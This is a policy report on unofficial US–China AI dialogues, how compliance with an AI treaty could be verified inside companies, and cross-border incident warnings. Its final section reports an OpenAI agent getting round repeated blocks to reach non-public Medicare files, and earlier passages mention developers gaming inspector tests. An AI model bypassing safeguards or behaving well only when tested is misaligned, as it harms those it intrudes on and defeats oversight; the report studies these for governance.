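The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation specialising in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the Geneva meetings. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the *Financial Times* that he wanted to bring together "key US and Chinese actors working on AI", as quoted in The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). According to DailyAI, which also relied on the *Financial Times*, the largest Chinese AI companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take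 part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

One unnamed participant said it would be impossible to set international standards for AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors". This was an odd claim, because the meeting lacked three of China's main developers. The Western participants could describe what happens inside a frontier company. The Chinese participants probably had closer links to their government, but they could not describe how ByteDance or Baidu works internally. The group would therefore have struggled to compare how American and Chinese companies test their models.

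The meetings were kept secret from the public, but the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials first, according to an unnamed negotiator cited in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Any of these governments could therefore have objected, or asked participants afterwards what they had heard. Almost everything known about the meetings comes from a few people who spoke to one newspaper.

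The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have been more open about their dialogue. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes a round in Munich in February 2025 with nearly 40 participants. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, gave speeches. The first of the three sessions was about terminology.

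The glossary gives American and Chinese definitions side by side, which is useful if one side's "safety" is the other side's "security", though this may seem like slow progress for a twelfth round. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this contribution modest, since it helps the two regulatory systems communicate but doesn't make their policies agree. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress then came in jumps.

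The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, has convened five sessions, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing session in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs*, the institute's second guide, that the signatories included people from companies. An employee's signature does not commit the company unless the company separately adopts the statement.

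It is hard to tell how often company staff attend such talks. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track Two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of which focused on frontier AI safety. A later commentary in Jewish World Review counted a dozen discussions since 2023. The two figures may not be comparable, because the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue alone had held twelve rounds by early 2025 and could be counted as one dialogue or as several discussions. Neither figure shows how many meetings included a developer's employee. Developers' employees did attend the Geneva meetings, and the Beijing statement had company signatories.

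### What company staff can add

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommended that the US government work closely with frontier developers on talks with China, because these companies know their products best. It added that governments should stay aware of the companies' own interests.

Much of what company participants know is about testing. Suppose a dialogue discusses whether both countries should test models for dangerous cyber skills before release. An academic can explain the published tests, but someone who runs them at a developer will also know how much a score depends on the tools testers give the model and how many weeks a careful test takes. Without that knowledge, the participants might recommend a two-day test that a dangerous model would pass because the testers hadn't tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

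Company staff may also have seen a test go wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders could read the published reports, but if OpenAI allowed it, one of its engineers could also tell Chinese experts which warning signs the staff had missed and which fixes had proved impractical. Hugging Face's staff could explain what the attack looked like to the company being attacked. Laboratories in both countries run agents in similar test environments, so the lessons would be useful even if the governments never signed anything.

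Company engineers can also use their experience to improve a treaty rule at a Track Two meeting, before states ratify it. In the notification example, an engineer might ask when a training run starts if the developer runs a small trial, stops to fix a fault and continues on more chips a week later.

A company employee who calls a rule unworkable may only mean that it is expensive. Other participants often cannot tell which is true, because the evidence is inside the company. Inviting staff from a second developer would give participants another account to compare with the claim, although competition law may limit what rivals can discuss or agree on.

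Engineers from Chinese and American companies have already worked on the same technical standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nongovernmental organisation, released two standards for security testing, one for generative AI applications and one for large language models. According to Concordia AI, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Tencent and others wrote or reviewed them. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group wrote most of the language model standard. The applications standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", which means that an AI system can do more than its task requires and may cause unintended harm. The engineers agreed on how to test a product despite trade rivalry, though they were not negotiating what a company may train.

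*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from Oxford, recommends that international industry groups either invite Chinese companies into their dialogues or set up separate ones with them. It singles out content provenance, which means tracing where an image or text came from. Provenance is a sensible place to start because companies can compare labelling methods without revealing much about how to build a stronger model.

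Chinese companies may also be more willing to take part than they were in 2023. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue, wrote on the CISS website in September 2026 that leaders of frontier laboratories in both countries had begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence. She included Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek. But his speaking publicly does not mean he would send staff to a private dialogue.

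### What company staff cannot say

Developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since competitors would like to know how much data went into a model, which experiments failed and what the next model can do. According to Guest and Williams, developers may not want employees to attend Track Two meetings, in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally.

Safety research is hard to separate from this information because some safety methods also make models more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It makes a model easier to steer away from harmful behaviour and better at doing what its users want, including users in an army or an intelligence agency. Guest and Williams add that work intended to make models easier to understand seems to have helped engineers build models that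 can handle longer texts. An American who shares a safety method with a Chinese laboratory may therefore also help it build a stronger product.

Participants can also reveal a country's capabilities without describing any method. If an engineer says that the company has moved most of its cyber testers to a new project, a listener may guess what its next model can do. Guest and Williams give three reasons why governments might care:

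- A rival could invest in ways to counter a strength or avoid competing with it.
- A rival could attack a weakness, such as an unreliable AI system in a power grid.
- A rival that had been cautious because it was unsure what the other side could do might take more risks.

It is less clear whether such disclosures also speed up the race to build AI. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of AI races. In the older model, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models make strong assumptions about how developers behave, so neither is much reason to hold or cancel a meeting.

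Export controls add a legal risk. American rules can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. The rules generally exempt published information, so a company's lawyers may tell its staff to discuss only published papers. The staff would then have less to add to what a well-read academic could offer.

However, Guest and Williams list many topics with a low risk of leaks, including lessons from risk assessments before release, outside audits, national regulation and red lines. They even include the technical details of some tests for capabilities that could help an AI system evade human oversight. A detailed test of whether an AI system can help make a biological weapon would be riskier to share, since the questions might guide someone who wanted to make one.

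Chinese participants may also have suspicions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on methods of testing models. But in a May 2026 article, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States alone. If Anthropic presented its own test as the standard for everyone, Chinese experts could see it as one of those rules. Letting both sides change the test would make that less likely.

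Listeners may not know whether someone is speaking for an employer. Suppose an Anthropic researcher tells a Chinese professor that the company would never release a model with a certain flaw, and Anthropic then releases one. The researcher may have been honest but lost the argument inside the company, but the professor will probably trust the next American less. Guest and colleagues advise convenors to make sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have. Americans can misread Chinese participants too. Chinese institutions tend to have closer ties to their government, so an American may take a Tsinghua scholar's personal opinion as a message from Beijing. The scholar, meanwhile, may feel unable to say anything that differs from official policy.

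### Did unofficial talks influence the US–China talks of 2024?

The secrecy that makes Track Two useful also makes its influence hard to prove. R. David Edelman, another former White House official in the Brookings dialogue, said that governments have "total deniability" about its results. An official who uses an idea from the dialogue doesn't have to say where it came from, and may prefer not to, while participants have a reason to believe that their work mattered. Strong evidence would be an official document that used an idea from a Track Two paper and cited it, or an official's testimony that the idea came from the talks.

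The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about five years old, and experts had also met at the two company meetings and the first sessions of the scientists' dialogues. Hass called the official meeting "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which suggests that unofficial talks do not reliably tell officials what the other side expects. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

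This suggests that Track Two had a limited effect on how the governments prepared, although it could not have made them agree on export controls. Participants may have warned officials about the mismatch and been ignored. Hass blames poor diplomatic preparation.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety institute MIRI, cites *Politico*'s report on the meeting. The agreement was a political understanding, not a treaty, and it had no way to check whether either side kept it.

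Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, says the May talks "produced" this understanding, while the Carnegie Endowment says they failed to deliver meaningful progress. Both could be partly right if the May meeting introduced officials to the subject and the leaders' own advisers then worked out the understanding. But the order of the meetings is not enough to show that the first one led to the understanding.

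Official diplomacy alone explains the evidence at least as well. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalled pushing hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda and China responding coldly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. In this account, China changed its mind because other countries expected the two powers to lead and because it saw little downside to talking. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so American officials did not need to get the idea from Track Two talks.

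Unofficial talks may still have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the nuclear understanding. Scholars at Tsinghua have worked on AI and national security with American counterparts for years, and some have good access to the government. But Hass and Edelman did not claim credit for the understanding when they defended Track Two in July 2026, although it would have been an obvious example. Perhaps they were being discreet. For now, the dialogue's influence on the understanding is plausible but undocumented.

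The ITU claims more broadly that statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing have "informed" official negotiations. That could mean that negotiators copied a sentence, or only that someone on a delegation had read the statement. The order of events doesn't show who influenced whom either. Premier Li Qiang talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI, two months before the scientists published theirs in Beijing. The scientists may have picked up a phrase already acceptable to the Chinese government, or some of them may have suggested it to officials before Davos, since their first session was in October 2023.

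### What Pugwash achieved

The effect of the Pugwash conferences is better documented. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. Negotiations for a test ban had stalled because the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union feared that they would spy. With sealed stations, fewer inspectors would need to visit. Soviet negotiators took up the proposal that autumn, and in December Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory.

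The documents show that Pugwash influenced a negotiating position, but the 1963 treaty did not include the stations it proposed. They were left out because the governments failed to agree on inspections and excluded underground tests from the ban.

Pugwash had a harder time in Washington than in Moscow, probably in part because the Soviet scientists had closer links to their government than the Americans did to theirs. Guest and colleagues expect a similar imbalance in AI dialogues with China. The Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared that critics would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Some groups ignored Pugwash's ideas because they thought it too pro-communist, others because they thought it too anti-communist. The scientists faced both complaints even though their technical advice was good, and employees of an American AI company who meet Chinese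 experts could face similar accusations.

Scientists' advice quickly became policy after a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. Researchers there discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms, and recommended precautions, which the US National Institutes of Health and similar organisations abroad adopted. Unlike the scientists at Pugwash, they did not have to bridge a conflict between hostile governments. The National Institutes of Health could also attach conditions to the research it funded, so it did not have to wait for a treaty.

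A frontier developer can act even faster than a funding agency. If an engineer came back from Geneva with a better way to test models, OpenAI or Anthropic could start using it without asking any government. In 2023 the participants said they hoped to encourage more investment in safety research, and a company can decide to invest on its own. But press accounts of the Geneva meetings do not mention any test that a company changed or any money it spent as a result.

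## How could an agreement be verified inside private companies?

States in an AI agreement would have to prove compliance without letting foreign inspectors see too much, which is the problem Pugwash's sealed seismic stations were meant to address. For AI, most of the evidence is inside private companies. Inspectors could start counting chips and interviewing staff fairly soon, but to check what the chips computed without learning a developer's secrets, they would need equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

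### What there is to check, and who has the evidence

No single company holds all the evidence:

| What to check | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production and sales records, serial numbers | Chip makers and their suppliers, then the buyers |
| Data centres | Building plans, electricity bills, cooling equipment | Data centre owners, cloud providers, power companies |
| Training runs | Code, training data, saved copies of the model, job schedules | The developer, while the cloud provider knows the hours and the power used |
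| Safeguards | The model itself, test results, filters, records of misuse | The developer |
| Releases | The public service, logs of internal use | Anyone can see the public service, but only the developer has the logs |

A chip maker can tell an inspector where it shipped 100,000 chips, but not what the buyer did with them. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, an inspector must test the model, and the parties must first agree on which test to use. The American reporting order of 2023 did not require developers to run particular tests, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

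Releases look easier, because anyone can try a public product. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that this would miss models a company uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the inspector's questions and behave well only for them. Baker and colleagues break the whole task into four questions:

1. Did the company really do the work that it declared?
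2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the chips in known data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have a large number of chips that they did not declare?

Anyone cheating would exploit whatever inspectors are worst at checking. For example, excellent checks on declared training would achieve little if a second data centre stayed hidden.

### Adding up the operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The time it needs to reach the limit is

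$t = \dfrac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}$ seconds,

or about 29 days. To check whether the developer stayed below the limit, an inspector would compare records from several companies:

- The chip maker's sales records and the serial numbers in the racks give the number of chips and their peak speed.
- The cloud provider's job schedule and bills give the hours.
- Electricity meters show whether the chips were working when the schedule says they were idle.
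- The developer's training log gives the size of the model and the amount of training data.

The total can also be calculated from the training log. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations. If the bills show that 100,000 chips ran for 29 days, the two sets of records agree at a use rate of 40%. If the bills show 46 days, the use rate appears to be only about 25%. The training may have been less efficient, or the chips may have spent 17 days on something else, which at 40% would be another 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

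The inspector can't measure the use rate directly. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. Chips also repeat some calculations because that can be quicker than fetching a stored result. These repeated operations use power, but the developer's total may leave them out.

Because of this uncertainty, an inspector may be unable to tell whether a training run was legal. If the inspector knows only that 100,000 chips trained a model for 25 days, the run could have used 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilization, which is legal, or 1.08 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is a violation.

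Inspectors could assume a high rate, so that a developer cannot hide extra work by being more efficient than they expected. But this puts honest developers at risk. If inspectors assume 50%, a developer that ran at 40% for 29 days can account for only 23 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a developer become more efficient. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which might be politically difficult if the developer belongs to a rival.

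Like the notification rule, the limit has to apply to all of a group's subsidiaries and sites combined. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let clusters of about 5,000 chips train one model jointly. Twenty such clusters could reach the limit in about 29 days.

If two developers rent chips in the same building, each can tell the inspector that the other used any chip-hours that are unaccounted for. An inspector therefore needs a record for each cluster, covering all its chip-hours no matter who used them, and a record for each model, covering every affiliate and site that worked on it.

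### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification in a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed. Each layer, if fully implemented, could in principle answer all four questions, so a cheat would have to defeat every layer in use.

The first layer of verification is inside the AI chips. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Approved software could then sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. This would give inspectors the most detail, but they would be relying on the chips they were checking, which a company in the inspected country may have designed. Researchers have broken similar security features, sometimes on a small budget. If a design were flawed, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

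Two layers of verification use separate devices, which specialists can design for security and add to existing chips. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check it against the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of this kind. The method would provide raw evidence of what a cluster did but would not find undeclared clusters. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power and temperature, while a separate group of trusted computers repeated parts of the declared work.

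The other three layers depend mainly on people. In a whistleblower programme, a developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies could investigate without the company's help.

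OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet about a violation would be hard, but a small, loyal team might keep one secret. Automation could reduce the number of people who need to know.

| Layer | Readiness | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Current chips are probably not secure enough | Chip makers must disclose and improve designs, and owners may have to replace chips |
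| Network taps | In research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Data centre owners must install them, equipment makers must adapt their products, and developers must share any decryption keys |
| Analog sensors and repeated work | The sensors can be simple, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Data centre owners must admit the sensors, and developers must supply code, data and saved models |
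| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness | Developers, cloud providers and chip makers must let staff meet inspectors |
| Interviews | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness | The same employers must make staff available |
| National intelligence | Already exists, with unclear effectiveness | None |

The verification layers that are ready to use are the least certain to work. Governments that wanted an agreement next year would rely mostly on people telling the truth and on what inspectors could see for themselves.

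### What inspectors could do soonest

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to prepare particular mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Estimated lead time | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Register their chips and report every sale |
| Counting chips during inspections | Under 1 year | Admit inspectors and show them serial numbers |
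| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | Under 2 years | Let foreign monitors watch what goes in and out |
| Seals and cameras that reveal tampering with chips | 1–5 years | Give access to chips at the factory or data centre |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | 2–4 years | Protect a secret key inside each chip and keep the chip online |

The estimates date from November 2024, but the years they give are counted from when the work is funded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. It also cites an assessment by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding audits, which include destroying sample chips to test them, are not yet feasible.

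Enforcing American export controls could give governments some practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established. A newer idea is for an inspector to choose particular chips and ask the buyer to send them back at short notice, which would be difficult if the buyer had smuggled them to another country. Audits of how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer are also new, and a government would learn more from them about how customers use the chips.

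Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that does not require anyone to see a developer's code. The data centre owner would divide the chips into pods of perhaps 128 and restrict the flow of data between pods. A pod needs little outside data to answer users' written questions, but pods training one large model together must exchange a great deal. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras. The restriction would hinder some legitimate services, such as generating video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat it.

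Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of the example's chips. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

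At the same speed and use rate as before, 10,000 hidden chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about 29. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set outright limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A lower limit would be much harder to enforce, since a thousand chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, in a building that satellites would probably miss.

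New chips are easier to track because they depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A cheater with a small secret site might need more computing power than the site can provide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that such a cheater would prefer to use large, monitored clusters as well, which would give inspectors a second chance to detect the cheating.

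### How to check without taking the secrets

Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, one who copies a model file leaves with the model itself. Developers therefore have good reason to fear theft, and their governments to fear espionage. The records an inspector examines could also reveal what the army or an intelligence agency uses the model for. But an inspector who sees only a locked building and a power bill cannot tell whether the developer followed the rules.

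The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors see what they need to answer a compliance question and the host limits what else they see. In a data centre, inspectors could choose racks at random, count the chips and read the serial numbers, while the operator covered screens and accompanied them. If the inspectors installed cameras, they could check the recordings on site under supervision. This works well for physical objects, but covering screens does not help when inspectors need to know what the chips computed.

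For that, both sides could use a trusted cluster. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the side under inspection would control the room around them, including the cables and everyone who left. A check on a training run could work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives the inspector a hash of each copy. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents.
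2. Afterwards, the inspector picks parts of the run at random.
3. The developer loads the saved copies, code and data for those parts into the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster compares the files with the hashes, repeats the training and checks that it gets nearly the same result.
5. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the room.

The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the developer divides it into 1,000 parts and has faked 5% of them. If the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is

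$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$.

Repeating the training is only useful if it exposes the fake. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could design data or code to fool the test, and that inspectors don't yet have reliable ways to detect this. The check also takes a lot of computing. Repeating sixty parts of a 10²⁶-operation run would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 35 days on 5,000 trusted chips of the same kind. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

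A hardware feature called Confidential Computing could do something similar without a separate building. Each side encrypts its information and releases it only to a program that both have approved and that runs in a protected part of the chip. The inspector can test the model without seeing its weights, and the developer cannot prepare for the questions because it cannot see them.

An inspector could test a company's AI model inside a secure enclave, a hardware feature that protects data while a chip processes it. The UK's AI Security Institute tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. However, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Enclaves may be secure enough for a friendly government and a willing company, but a rival intelligence service would try much harder to break them.

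Another drawback of a pass or fail result is that a human inspector who sees something odd will want to ask more questions, and each answer reveals a little more information. Evaluators working inside a developer could investigate more freely, but few governments would let a rival's officials do that job. The parties could agree beforehand on how much information may leave the developer and what happens if it isn't enough.

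### Has the company cheated, or the state?

A company may deceive its own government. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised when regulators were testing a diesel car and reduced emissions during the test. If an AI developer deceived its government in a similar way, the government would probably want to help the inspectors. It could demand documents, question staff and compare the developer's account with the cloud provider's.

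A state may also cheat with a company's help. After the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it hid much of its weapons programme in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian work. A state that hid a programme inside an AI developer in the same way could make the schedules, bills and meter readings match. An employee who reported the violation might be charged with treason. Inspectors would then need evidence the state could not alter, such as a foreign chip maker's sales records, satellite images, intelligence, or readings from devices that both sides had examined.

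Scher and Thiergart assume that a state may spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. Few companies could spend that much on evasion without their government noticing, so verifying a determined state's compliance is much more expensive than ordinary regulation.

If State B finds an illegal training run in State A, it will want to know who was responsible before it accuses State A of more than poor supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report to work this out. State A's officials should normally discover the violation before foreign inspectors do. If they report it, State A was probably not involved, but if they say nothing about a run they could hardly have missed, it probably was.

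The reporting test can give the wrong answer. State A's regulator may be too small or unskilled to notice a violation, which is plausible since some governments have few staff for this work. A guilty government might also blame the company once it expected to be caught. State B could learn more by asking State A to pause the cluster and let inspectors interview the staff. An innocent government would have less to lose by agreeing, though it might still refuse in order to protect military secrets. State A may have broken the treaty either way, but the other parties would probably respond more harshly to deliberate cheating.

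### How inspectors got into chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, shows that states can agree to foreign inspections of private industry. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics.

The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Phosgene is in the least restricted schedule. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare its production, and a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes is also open to inspection. Each government collects declarations from its companies and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

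OPCW inspectors then visit a selection of the plants, usually with a few days' notice. They compare the declaration with the equipment and records, and may take samples. They can set the software on their testing instrument to report only chemicals on the lists, which lets them check compliance without revealing the rest of the plant's chemistry. The inspectors' instrument already works, while AI researchers are still seeking something similar in a trusted cluster.

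The convention also allows challenge inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a visit to any site in that country, which has no right under the treaty to refuse. The country can limit what inspectors see through managed access, for example by removing papers, covering equipment or logging off computers, but must then try to answer their concerns in some other way.

The chemical industry helped design these rules. During the 1980s, chemical associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators and met them in Geneva. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra. Companies knew which production records existed and which inspections would interrupt work, and they pressed for strong protection of trade secrets. They also wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, which Iraq had recently used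 against Iran and its own Kurdish population.

Starting in 1988, governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants to test the draft rules. Britain also practised challenge inspections at sensitive military sites, which helped develop managed access. By the time states had to accept foreign inspectors, officials had watched their colleagues look for violations and had seen what a visit might reveal.

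The American industry's main association then campaigned for ratification. The convention restricts trade with states outside it, and the association warned that companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But Congress did not pass the implementing law until 1998, and inspections of American industry began only in 2000.

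That law weakened the inspections because it lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A legislature could weaken an AI treaty in the same way by letting its government refuse access to a data centre used for military work.

The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections, which suggests that companies can tolerate them. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and investigators found gaps in its declaration. Routine visits to commercial plants were unlikely to expose a programme run by a government's military and scientists. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could prompt an accusation in return.

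### Why inspectors never got into biological plants

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections. In 1995 its parties began to negotiate a protocol that would add one. By spring 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a full draft of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

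In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed that year. The protocol was therefore never tested, and the convention still has no inspectors.

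The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed random visits to its plants because an inspector could use a swab to take a sample of a drug-producing microbe that a company may have spent years developing. Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994, under a separate arrangement between Russia, the United States and Britain, and accounts of the negotiations often cite that experience as a reason for the industry's distrust. The American government was also an obstacle, because it wanted to protect its own biodefence research and some officials doubted that any inspection could prove much.

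Biology makes inspection difficult. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, in equipment it also uses for vaccines, and can destroy the evidence quickly. Finding a pathogen may prove little, since the laboratory could be studying it to develop a treatment.

Large training runs resemble chemical production in that they have inputs inspectors could measure: many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and several weeks of time. AI inspectors would also have far fewer companies to visit than the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does. But a frontier AI developer would have much more reason to resist or cheat than a chemical company, because a limit on training could stop it from building its next main product, while chemical companies could usually obey the Chemical Weapons Convention without giving up theirs.

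Checking a model after training is more like checking a biological laboratory. The file is easy to copy, and the same model can help someone repair software or attack it. An inspector who found a copy on a server would not know how its owner intended to use it. A treaty that only limited large training runs could therefore probably borrow more from the chemical convention than one that also tried to control how companies and governments use models.

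AI companies and governments could run trial inspections before they agree on any treaty. The first trial inspections at chemical plants took place about four years before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues recommend testing verification methods in pilot programmes, then having skilled attackers try to defeat them. For example, a cloud provider could let a friendly government's inspectors estimate the size of a training run from bills, schedules and meters, then compare their estimate with the actual size.

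## Who warns another state when a company's AI causes harm?

A government can't warn another state about a dangerous AI incident it doesn't know about. When the AI belongs to a company, the company usually learns first, and it may wait weeks before telling anyone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI told Australia in September. Later that month the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The two governments have not published what would trigger a warning or what companies would have to report.

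The developer usually knows first because it keeps the records of what its agents did. The organisation that an agent breaks into may notice nothing, or may see an attack without knowing who is behind it. The developer's government learns of the incident only if someone tells it. An incident channel could carry a message from Washington to Beijing in minutes, but only once Washington knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, therefore thinks both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

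### The Medicare breach, step by step

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got round repeated blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

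In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from them, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) dates the public announcement:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) | |
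| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 1 day |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 4 days |
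| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York, where it is still 23 September | 5 days |

The whole sequence took 97 days. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, with both dates in the same time zone. The best-known figure for the delay is 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* repeats that figure.

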